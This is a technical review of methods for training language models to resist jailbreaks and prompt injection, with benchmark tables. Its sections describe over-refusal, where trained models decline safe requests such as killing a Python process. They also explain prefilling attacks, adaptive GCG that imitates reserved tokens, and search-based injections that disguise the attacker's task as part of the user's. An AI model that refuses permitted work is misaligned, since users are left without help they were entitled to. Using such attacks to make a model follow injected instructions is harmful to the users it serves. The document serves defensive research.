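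The developer also no longer has to choose a rejected response, and the responses stay on-policy throughout training. However, the frozen model is conditioned on the response prefix as well as the page. Once the prefix contains the first few words of the advertisement, the frozen model may assign the rest a high probability even on the clean page. The signal is therefore probably strongest where the response first turns towards the attacker's goal, and weaker after that.

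Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B this way on simple injections not found by search. An attacker model trained against it succeeded in 9.0% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. But a search by Chen and colleagues, with 800 attempts per case, succeeded in 86.7% of cases.

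## Jailbreak defences that work on the response

Peng and colleagues' method scores each token the model writes rather than the whole response. Researchers have applied the same idea to jailbreak defence, after trying simpler ways of training on harmful responses. A model that has learned to avoid one harmful response may still write another, because harmful help can be worded in endless ways, whereas one refusal can answer almost any harmful request.

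### Safety only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that much of a chat model's safety training affects only the first few tokens of its response. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they started each response with "I cannot fulfill", the share fell to 5.4%, because a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

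The safety-trained chat version refuses nearly all of these instructions, but Qi and colleagues could get around this by writing the start of its response themselves. When they supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful help 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. Researchers call this a prefilling attack. Anyone can do it with a model they can download, but most users of a hosted chatbot can't because they don't control the start of the response. The weakness matters for ordinary jailbreaks too, because GCG usually searches for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely and relies on the model to continue from there.

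Newer models are also vulnerable to prefilling. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), prefilling raised the average attack success rate by 39.5 percentage points, to 42.6%, against a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to refuse. Against a small Gemma model, the rate rose by 58.6 points, to 65.1%.

A loss on whole responses can hide this weakness. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if training cuts only the first token's probability, from 0.5 to one in a million, the whole response becomes 500,000 times less likely. But if an attacker gets past that token, the rest of the response is as likely as before. The DPO loss also depends only on each response's total log-probability, so even when a rejected response has a very low total, training may not have made the tokens in its middle less likely.

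How far into a response DPO suppresses harmful tokens depends on how the training is done. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of a harmful response. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to refuse after it has already begun to help. Each recovery example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The developer puts the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer into the response and trains the model to continue with the refusal:

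$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k})$$

In half of the examples $k$ is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. In the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. These examples read oddly because they break off a harmful answer mid-sentence to refuse. Human writers would hardly ever write one, which may be why ordinary safety training doesn't teach this behaviour.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triples. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve utility.

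| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, a second set of instructions | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Qi and colleagues' training almost eliminated the weakness it targeted. It also helped against GCG, although none of the training examples contained a prompt found by search. This is the closest jailbreak counterpart to target-side training, because the developer varies only the response. If GCG searched for a prompt that produces an agreeable opening, as it usually does, the result may overstate how well the defence works. An attacker who knew about the training would search for a prompt that keeps the harmful answer going. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may defeat their method.

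The score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and five other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. None of the six was designed to measure whether the model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous.

Recovery training may partly teach models to act on information they already have. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at that marker is a much clearer sign that the response is harmful than the surrounding text is, and the signal gets stronger as the harmful text gets longer.

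### From harmful responses back to prompts

Recovery examples start from plain requests, so they don't expose the model to the many ways a user might phrase one. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training generally neglects this variety. Models that resist optimised strings can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses harmful responses to generate more varied prompts.

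An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it cannot easily produce a prompt for a given response. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so given a harmful response, it can fill in a prompt that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts this way for each of 100 harmful behaviours and tried them on the model they wanted to defend. For each behaviour, they kept the 16 prompts whose responses were most harmful.

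DAT then adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the numbers that represent each prompt's tokens, which avoids a search over text. Hu and colleagues don't limit its size, only the number of steps used to find it. The perturbation maximises

$$\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)$$

and training lowers the same quantity, so the harmful answer $h$ becomes less likely and the refusal $r$ more likely. This is the margin from the full inner problem, with the harmful answer as the attacker target. The target stays fixed while the input changes, so DAT is closer to input-side than to target-side training, even though it begins with the response.

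The loss contains the same two log-probabilities as DPO but lacks the function that shrinks DPO's updates as training proceeds, so this part of the loss can keep lowering the harmful answer's probability indefinitely. A similar penalty made Jain and colleagues' models collapse into repetition. Hu and colleagues prevent this with a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to that of the original model.

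### Does the diffusion model cover the natural prompts?

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. Let $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the harmful prompts that occur in natural language, where the worst case covers only the permitted perturbations of each prompt. Let $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

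$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The closer the diffusion model's prompts are to natural language, the better the training loss approximates the real one.

The theorem gives little indication of how close the diffusion model comes. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the bound is $2M$, but any two averages between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most that much anyway. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and two distributions over long strings can easily have almost no overlap. DAT also trains on 16 selected prompts per behaviour, not on the diffusion model's whole distribution. The theorem concerns an average over natural prompts, whereas an attacker can pick the worst one.

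Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each half of DAT separately and with both together, then tested each version on 100 new harmful requests. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, Best-of-N tries 1,000 random changes to the text, and Inpainting uses prompts from the diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeds, including repeated sampling of responses to the unchanged request.

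| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT needs both diffusion prompts and perturbations because they protect against different attacks. But the evidence for the diffusion prompts comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack, which uses the same generator as the training. On the other three attacks, the model trained with perturbations alone does about as well as DAT. The results therefore don't show that DAT covers natural language better in general.

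The number of prompts and their effectiveness also matter. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the ASR of Inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, it was 61%. This comparison seems to support choosing prompts that work against the model. Hu and colleagues take it as support for matching the natural distribution, but the best 16 of 1,000 prompts are an unrepresentative sample of what the diffusion model writes.

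In an outside comparison, DAT had a small advantage over an earlier fixed-target method on attacks it didn't train on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested both methods on three models with seven attacks. DAT led to less harmful responses in 19 of the 21 combinations, though often only slightly. Neither method helped much against an attack that disguises requests as code. DAT lowered Llama's average harmfulness score on this attack only from 22.3 to 19.0 out of 100. Chen's group suggest that fixed harmful answers expose the model to too narrow a range of bad behaviour. Their own method, which perturbs the model's hidden states without any target answer, lowered the score to 8.3.

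### What a fixed response leaves undetermined

Akhondzadeh and colleagues state this concern about fixed responses as two propositions. They define the recovery probability as the chance that a model ends up refusing after a given response prefix. A model that nearly always refuses when it starts with an empty response may still have almost no chance of recovering once it has begun to help.

Proposition 1 concerns prefixes that training never reaches. Suppose the attacked model writes a particular compliant opening once in 10,000 responses, and neither that opening nor anything after it appears in the training loss. Two models can then have the same loss even though one always recovers from the opening and the other never does. Their refusal rates would differ by at most 0.01 percentage points when responses are sampled from the beginning, but by 100 points under a prefilling attack that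 used this opening.

According to Proposition 2, penalising a harmful reference answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the next word of the reference answer is "First". Training can reduce that word's probability to zero, but the probability then moves to other words. It may move to a word that starts a refusal, or to "Begin", after which the model gives the same help in different words. If the loss doesn't evaluate either continuation, it is equally low in both cases.

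Both proofs assume that a model's behaviour after one prefix can change independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, the same parameters control both. After training on only 256 triples, Qi's model recovered from more than 95% of the openings in a 330-answer test. So although the propositions identify behaviour that the loss doesn't require, training may still produce it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues had a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B continue from the openings of harmful answers. With eight-token openings, the model almost never refused directly, but it rarely went on to help. It usually failed by stopping early or repeating meaningless tokens.

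Compared with the original model, DAT raised the log-probability of its own stock refusal by 4.0 per token on average, and lowered that of harmful answers by 106 and generic refusals by 46. Training seems to have made almost everything except that stock refusal extremely unlikely, as one might expect from a penalty that never fades. This would leave the model with no sensible continuation once a prefilled opening rules out that refusal.

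### Scoring the model's own responses

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method, trains on whatever the model writes under attack. Each round has these steps:

1. Run a collection of attacks against the current model and keep prompts that succeed.
2. Let the model, called the student, write new responses to those prompts.
3. Give a frozen copy, called the teacher, the plain harmful request without the attack. At every position in the student's response, record which next tokens the teacher would choose.
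4. Train the student to choose more like the teacher.

The student then becomes the starting point, and the teacher, for the next round. At position $t$ the loss is

$$D_t=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attack prompt, $x$ is the plain request, $y_{<t}$ is the response prefix and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The student is $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher is $\pi_0$.

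Suppose that at some point in a harmful response, the student assigns a probability of 90% to a word that continues it and 10% to a word that begins a refusal, while the teacher assigns them 1% and 99%. The loss is $0.9\log 90+0.1\log(0.1/0.99)$, or about 3.8. Because the student's probabilities weight the sum, most of the loss comes from the word that continues the harmful response, which is likely under the student and unlikely under the teacher.

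Peng and colleagues' signal estimates the same quantity from a single sampled token. It would be −4.5 if the student wrote the first word and +2.3 if it wrote the second, which averages to −3.8. ASD calculates the sum directly, but to save memory it tracks only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

This loss is averaged over the tokens of only those responses that a judge rates as harmful. A second term, the benign anchor, applies the same loss to responses to ordinary prompts. The student and teacher receive the same prompt in this term, so it keeps the student's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to that of the model it started from.

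ASD changes the supervision that the model gets from each attack, but it still depends on a search for attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran about 228,000 attempts before each round, using GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN. Over five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B, they ran more than 1.1 million attempts. They found 32,894 successful attacks against the original model and 11 in the last search.

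### When the teacher has to refuse

Proposition 3 relates the student's recovery probability to the teacher's. After any response prefix $w$,

$$\big|r_{\mathrm{student}}(\tilde x,w)-r_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

Here $r$ is the recovery probability and $K(w)$ is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's complete continuations after $w$, which equals the expected sum of the token losses over the continuation. If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so the student recovers at least 85% of the time if the teacher recovers 95% of the time, and at most 20% if the teacher recovers 10% of the time.

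The bound is informative only when the two match very closely. A 200-token continuation with an average loss of 0.01 per token has a $K(w)$ of 2, so the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. ASD's actual loss is also looser than the theory because it averages over tokens instead of summing over them and skips responses that the judge rates harmless.

A bigger difficulty is that the teacher may continue the student's harmful answer instead of refusing. The teacher reads the plain request, but it also reads the student's partly written answer as if it were its own. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models often continue from such an opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues drop requests that the teacher answers harmfully from the beginning, but this doesn't test whether it would recover halfway through an answer. For Llama-3-8B, they also tell the teacher that the request is harmful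 and that it must refuse.

In practice, the trained student recovers more often than its first teacher did. The proposition can't explain this, since it only shows that the two stay close. The improvement may happen because each round's student becomes the next teacher, so small gains can build up.

### Results on Qwen2.5-14B

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested each defence on 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used in training, with roughly 3,300 attempts per request across five attacks. They also applied two rounds of ASD to a model already trained with DAT. XSTest measures how many of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe the model answers.

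| Training | Any attack | PAIR | Inpainting | MMLU | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 98% | 78.9% | 84% |
| DAT | 44% | 35% | 11% | 77.3% | 50% |
| ASD | 14% | 3% | 11% | 78.2% | 31% |
| DAT, then ASD | 1% | 0% | 1% | 75.5% | 35% |

The 44% for DAT is much higher than the 18% that Hu and colleagues report for the same model. Nearly all of the difference comes from PAIR, which never succeeded in their test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a stronger version of PAIR, which also succeeds twice as often as Hu and colleagues' version against the undefended model.

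ASD's training included PAIR attacks, while DAT's didn't. On Inpainting, which both methods used in training, each has an ASR of 11%. ASD's advantage may therefore come from training on more kinds of attack, not from better supervision.

A comparison on Llama-3-8B comes closer to isolating the effect of the supervision. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the same kinds of attack but trained the model to reproduce the teacher's written refusals, without scoring the model's own responses. After one round, the attack success rate (ASR) was 51% and XSTest compliance was 40%. ASD did better on both measures after its third round, with an ASR of 34% and compliance of 60%. Two more rounds of training on written refusals lowered the ASR to 2%, but compliance fell to 4%. After its seventh round, ASD had an ASR of 8% and compliance of 44%.

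However, ASD's training also used a lower learning rate, and half of its benign prompts were safe ones that sound harmful, which could by itself raise XSTest compliance. The only comparison with matched settings lasted one round. After that round, attacks on ASD still succeeded 98% of the time and its XSTest compliance was 76%, so it was more helpful and much less safe than the model trained on written refusals.

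### Refusing safe requests

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero, so a low ASR is only useful alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the benign anchor from one round of ASD on Llama, attacks succeeded on only 1% of the requests, but the model complied with none of the 250 safe prompts.

The anchor prevents this extreme but not the general problem. On Qwen, ASD raised the refusal rate from the original model's 8% to 68% on safe prompts that contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "kill", and from 4% to 64% on safe prompts that use figurative language. Each category has only 25 prompts, but these differences are far too large to be chance. One response described terminating a Python process as inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. The model seems to react to dangerous-sounding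 words rather than to what the user wants, though the test doesn't establish this.

The damage barely shows on multiple-choice tests. ASD lowered Qwen's score by 0.7 points on MMLU, but by 53 points on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe requests that sound harmful. Luoyu Chen and colleagues found that DAT also increased such refusals, raising Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench, a similar benchmark, from 10.0% to 27.4%. An earlier fixed-target method raised it to 38.4%.

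The two methods also refuse in different ways. All 112 of the DAT model's flat refusals on XSTest were the same sentence. The ASD model refused flatly once and indirectly 169 times, for example by giving an unjustified warning followed by part of an answer. This fits their training, since DAT rewards one refusal and ASD rewards the teacher's whole range of likely responses. ASD's more varied refusals did not make the model more helpful.

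Recovery training could perhaps reduce over-refusal if it also taught models to correct reasoning that leads to unnecessary refusals. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts the responses to some harmful requests with 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model, and the responses to safe requests with reasoning that leans towards an unnecessary refusal. Training applies only to the text that follows, so the model has to correct the mistake in either case.

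### The same supervision against prompt injection

SecOPD, the token-scoring method of Peng and colleagues, solves an easier problem than ASD because a prompt injection can be left out of the teacher's input. The teacher then reads a harmless request and harmless data, so it needs no safety training to give a good answer. Peng and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because removing the attack still leaves a harmful request. ASD handles jailbreaks by requiring a teacher that refuses such requests.

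SecOPD also needs no search during training. Peng and colleagues built its 19,000 examples in much the same way as Meta-SecAlign does. It needs no judge to decide whether the attack succeeded, because the teacher's probabilities provide all the feedback.

To see whether scoring each token helps, Peng and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Like SecOPD, GRPO learns from responses the model writes during training, but it gives each whole response a single reward. A trained attacker succeeded against this model in 61.2% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 9.0% for SecOPD. The GRPO run used a different mix of injections, so token scoring may not explain the whole gap.

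In one example, the user asked for a definition of biodiversity, and the injection was an instruction to append a sentence about winter. The Meta-SecAlign and GRPO models answered the question and added the sentence, while the SecOPD model only answered the question. Token scores should help most with mixed responses like the first two.

The results for agents are less impressive. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against SecOPD 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 0.7% for GRPO. SecOPD sometimes resisted an injection but still failed to complete the user's task. When an injection was present, it completed the task 79.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for Meta-SecAlign. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, it completed only 50.5% under attack, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model.

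Without attacks, SecOPD averaged 88.1% on seven utility benchmarks, the same as the undefended model. But when Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved, they found 20 in which SecOPD's final answer was corrupted or belonged to an unrelated problem.

The method also discourages the student from mentioning the injection in its reasoning, because the teacher never sees the injection. A monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of an attack may therefore find fewer of them.

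## How the trained models fare against adaptive attacks

Most of the results so far come from static attacks, but a determined attacker would study the model and keep changing the injection until it worked. Anyone can download an open model's weights and use them to compute gradients and run GCG. An attacker without the weights can only send text and read the responses. Since an attacker with the weights can do that too, resisting GCG isn't enough to make an open model safe.

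StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and LocalAlign never train on optimised wordings, so the question is whether their resistance carries over to them.

### Attackers who have the weights

Gong and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with three of these defences. They used AlpacaFarm, where every injection is an instruction to print the same word, and allowed 500 search steps per case. Their adaptive version also imitates the reserved tokens that mark off the data, using other tokens that the model represents similarly.

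| Defence | Static | GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 26.9% | 92.3% |
| StruQ | 9.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.4% | 0% | 2.4% |
| LocalAlign | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

In a test of 208 cases, adaptive GCG succeeded five times against Meta-SecAlign and once against LocalAlign. Gong and colleagues call this an 80% reduction, but a difference of four cases could easily be due to chance.

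Ordinary GCG seems to be a weak attack here. It succeeded against the undefended model much less often than a static template did, so its failure against a defended model is poor evidence that no working injection exists.

The loss curves for adaptive GCG show a clearer advantage for LocalAlign. The loss is the negative log-probability of the attacker target, and with LocalAlign it was higher at the end of the search than it was with Meta-SecAlign at the start. But Gong and colleagues also report that the loss for Meta-SecAlign quickly fell to near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% success rate in the table. A loss of 0.1 would mean about a 90% chance of producing the target. Perhaps the loss only looks close to zero on the scale of the graph.

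In the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues report much higher success rates for their own adaptive GCG, which ran for the same number of steps and also used 208 AlpacaFarm cases. The attack succeeded 87.0% of the time against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 28.8% against SecAlign and 20.7% against Meta-SecAlign. Gong and colleagues tested the Meta-SecAlign model that Chen's group released, so both groups apparently attacked the same model, but Gong's group had 5 successes and Chen's had 43. This may be because Chen's group checked for success throughout each search and stopped at the first one, whereas testing only the final string would miss some successes. Gong's group don't say when they checked. LocalAlign's 0.5% can therefore be compared with Gong's 2.4%, but not with Chen's 20.7%.

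The larger Llama-3.3-70B was easier to attack. Adaptive GCG succeeded 53.8% of the time against the SecAlign version and 47.1% against the Meta-SecAlign version. LocalAlign's results on small models therefore may not hold for larger ones.

### GCG with more varied targets

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) object that the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one injected instruction, which always asked for the same word. Such a test can make a defence look better than it is. They varied both the user's task and the injected one, and ran GCG against the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct versions of both defences. The tasks came from OpenPromptInjection, which combines seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation, and MMLU-PI, which pairs one multiple-choice question with another.

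| Defence | OpenPromptInjection: GCG | OpenPromptInjection: adaptive GCG | MMLU-PI: GCG | MMLU-PI: adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These figures are attack success values, which measure how well the model's response in each case matches the correct answer to the injected task. A multiple-choice answer scores 0 or 1, but a summary can get partial credit, so an average of 0.46 doesn't necessarily mean that the attack succeeded in 46% of cases.

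On MMLU-PI, the measure can also count a coincidence as a successful attack. If the right answer to the user's question is A and the answer to the injected question is C, a model that ignores the injection but wrongly answers C still adds to the attack's score. SecAlign answered only 34% of clean questions correctly. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three letters, this would happen about 22% of the time. Coincidences may therefore account for all of the static attack's score of 0.14 against SecAlign, but the GCG scores are much too high to be explained this way.

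The samples are small, with 50 cases on OpenPromptInjection and 25 on MMLU-PI. SecAlign's 0.88 under adaptive GCG is 22 of 25 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 97%. Even the lower bound is more than twice the 28.8% that Chen's group found for SecAlign on AlpacaFarm, although the base models differ slightly.

MMLU-PI is also one of the few tests that combine an attack wording found by search with a target in the same format as the correct response. GCG scored 0.72 on MMLU-PI and 0.24 on OpenPromptInjection, which would fit the idea that such targets are more dangerous. But the score may also be higher because the MMLU-PI target is a single letter, which a search can easily make likely. And when Jia and colleagues tested a SecAlign model built from the base version of Llama-3-8B, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.68 and 0.64.

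They also found a larger loss of utility than the original papers reported. On clean OpenPromptInjection tasks, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The original papers compared the models' answers with those of an older model. This comparison can hide a loss if both the defended and undefended models easily beat the older one.

### Templates that imitate the reserved tokens

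An attacker can also put the imitation tokens into a fixed template. This requires access to the numbers that represent each token, but the attacker doesn't have to search for a wording by trial and error on the model. Gong and colleagues tested such templates on the six datasets that LocalAlign didn't train on.

| Dataset | Llama: Meta-SecAlign | Llama: LocalAlign | Qwen: Meta-SecAlign | Qwen: LocalAlign |
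|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.0% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| Qasper | 56.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| InjecAgent | 6.4% | 0% | 68.2% | 15.7% |
| SEP | 2.5% | 0.3% | 20.7% | 2.2% |
| MMLU | 24.0% | 0.2% | 89.4% | 9.1% |
| Open-Prompt | 8.5% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

LocalAlign did better than Meta-SecAlign in every comparison, but imitating the tokens still raised LocalAlign's ASR from 8% to 23% on HotpotQA with Llama, and from 4.6% to 15.7% on InjecAgent with Qwen. Meta-SecAlign's ASR sometimes rose much more. With Qwen on MMLU, it went from 11.6% to 89.4%, which suggests that the model had learned to rely heavily on the exact tokens around the data.

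Gong and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA is difficult because the model has to combine several passages, one of which contains the injection. That may be part of the reason, but LocalAlign's ASR on the same dataset was only 4% with Qwen. Without a defense, Qwen followed these injections 30% of the time and Llama 78%, so the base model matters too.

Adapting a template can also make it less effective. On InjecAgent with Llama, the ordinary templates succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 13.5% of the time and the adapted ones 6.4%. An attacker would use whichever worked better, so 13.5% is the relevant figure.

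### Attackers who see only responses

Attacks that need only the model's responses do far more damage. In the SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign with three of them. A genetic search keeps a pool of injections and has a language model write new ones based on the best so far. TAP has a language model refine injections along several branches and drop the unpromising ones. Each search gets up to 800 attempts per case. The third, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against the specific defended model, then gets ten attempts per case.

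The table gives the results on SEP.

| Model | Static | Genetic, ASR@800 | TAP, ASR@800 | PISmith, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |

Meta-SecAlign blocks nearly all the static attacks but very few of the adaptive ones. The adaptive tests use 1,024 cases each, so chance can't explain the gap.

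Lenient judging can't explain it either. SEP's official test searches for a word that should appear only if the model followed the injection, but the search also matches parts of other words, such as "cat" in "indicate". Chen and colleagues therefore also required nine judgements from three language models to agree that the model had complied. They checked 1,024 responses by hand and found no errors with this rule and 67 false successes with the text search alone. The stricter rule probably also explains why the static ASR for Qwen is 2.9% here and 6.4% in the Meta-SecAlign paper.

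The result also holds for agents. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign's static ASR was only 2.2%. With up to 800 attempts, the genetic search succeeded in 65 of 80 cases (81.3%) against the undefended model and in 63 of the same 80 (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign, so the defence made almost no difference to how often this attack eventually worked. The adaptive test covers only those 80 of the benchmark's 949 cases, so the static and adaptive figures aren't from the same sample.

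It did make the attack slower and more expensive. Among successful attacks, the median number of attempts rose from 13 to 53 and the median cost from $0.43 to $2.56. The increase would matter for an attack on one low-value target, but $2.56 is little to spend on getting an agent to make a payment.

### Is 800 attempts too generous?

On AgentDojo, the median successful attack took 53 attempts, so an attacker who stopped there would still have succeeded in about 39% of the cases. With 800 attempts allowed, even a 0.19% chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce the overall success rate of 78.8%, if every attempt had the same independent chance. But the median successful attack would then take about 258 attempts. Either the search uses failed attempts to improve later ones, or some cases are much easier than others.

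A better objection is that Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the user's request, the original data and the format in which the model receives them. The owner of Hotel C doesn't know exactly what a stranger will ask, and normally can't see the assistant's answer. The owner would have to test injections on a copy of the model or through an ordinary account, guessing at the request, and then publish the one that worked best. The reported rates are therefore probably higher than a real attacker would get with the same number of attempts. How much higher depends on whether an injection found for one request also works for others, which these tests don't measure.

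Attackers may not need to adapt. DTaP-Bench's prewritten injections succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 50.8% of cases without a defence and 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign. AgentDojo's static attack uses one standard template that is easy to resist, which partly explains the 2.2% ASR there.

An attacker can also use a kind of input that the training left out. Chen and colleagues used an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto an image, with up to 1,600 attempts. Across three kinds of goal, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 80% to 100% against the undefended model. In the test that used a real agent program, it succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign (92%) than against the undefended model (80%). Meta-SecAlign trains only on text, so images are outside its intended use, but agents that browse the web routinely read them.

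### LocalAlign against a trained attacker

LocalAlign has been tested against one adaptive attack that needs only the model's responses. Gong and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each defence and tested it on HotpotQA and Qasper. Averaged over the two datasets, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time without a defence, 65.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% with LocalAlign.

This is the best evidence that near targets help against an attacker who adapts. Judging by the figures, the test used about 200 cases in total, which would put the 95% confidence interval for LocalAlign at roughly 20% to 32%. That is far below Meta-SecAlign's rate, but one in four attacks still succeeded. LocalAlign's advantage also seems smaller than against static attacks. Meta-SecAlign's ASR is about two and a half times LocalAlign's under PISmith, compared with about six times under static attacks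 on the same two datasets with Llama. This comparison is only approximate because Gong and colleagues don't say which base model they used for the PISmith test.

LocalAlign's 25.5% can't be compared with the 95.1% that Chen's group found for Meta-SecAlign using the same kind of attack. Meta-SecAlign scored 65.0% in Gong's test, so the different dataset and setup account for a large part of the gap. Chen's attacker also had ten attempts per case, while Gong and colleagues don't state how many theirs had.

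### Why GCG did not predict these results

GCG found almost no successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign in Gong's test, although it can evaluate up to 256,000 candidates per case. The genetic search succeeded in 89.1% of cases on SEP within 800 attempts. Nobody has published a test of both attacks on the same cases, so the datasets may explain some of this difference. But Meta-SecAlign's static ASRs are similar on the two datasets, at 1.4% on AlpacaFarm and 1.8% on SEP, and the attacks differ in ways that would favour the genetic search.

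GCG searches for an input that makes one exact response more likely. If a small change to the input makes the model much more likely to follow the injected instruction, but in slightly different words, GCG's loss may barely change. Searches that need only the model's responses reward any progress towards the attacker's goal. This feedback is especially useful against a model trained on preference pairs, because that training can make a particular response extremely unlikely without making the model much less likely to follow the instruction.

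GCG changes only a short string beside a fixed injection, usually producing gibberish, while a language model can rewrite the whole injection. Chen and colleagues found that many successful attacks on their own model presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. GCG is unlikely to find such an explanation by changing one token at a time.

A high GCG loss, such as LocalAlign's, shows only that the search failed from its particular starting point, and a better injection might still succeed. Jia and colleagues point out that defences for image classifiers often looked strong until someone designed an attack for them, and the same seems to be happening here.

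LocalAlign's GCG test is also limited because its only target is the word that AlpacaFarm's injections ask for, which is far from the correct response in nearly every case. Researchers have therefore hardly tested LocalAlign on optimised wording whose target is close to the correct response, a combination that neither kind of training uses. The attack with imitation tokens comes closest, but it adapts the template to the defence without searching for a wording.

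The PISmith test may not fill the gap either, even though it uses HotpotQA and Qasper. Gong and colleagues say they followed PISmith's data sources, which seem to come from the benchmark by Geng and colleagues. That benchmark uses far targets on both datasets, so LocalAlign's 25.5% may also be a result for far targets.

### The missing test of LocalAlign

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of LocalAlign under the 800-attempt searches. Chen and colleagues mention the method in the SecPO paper but don't include it in their experiments.

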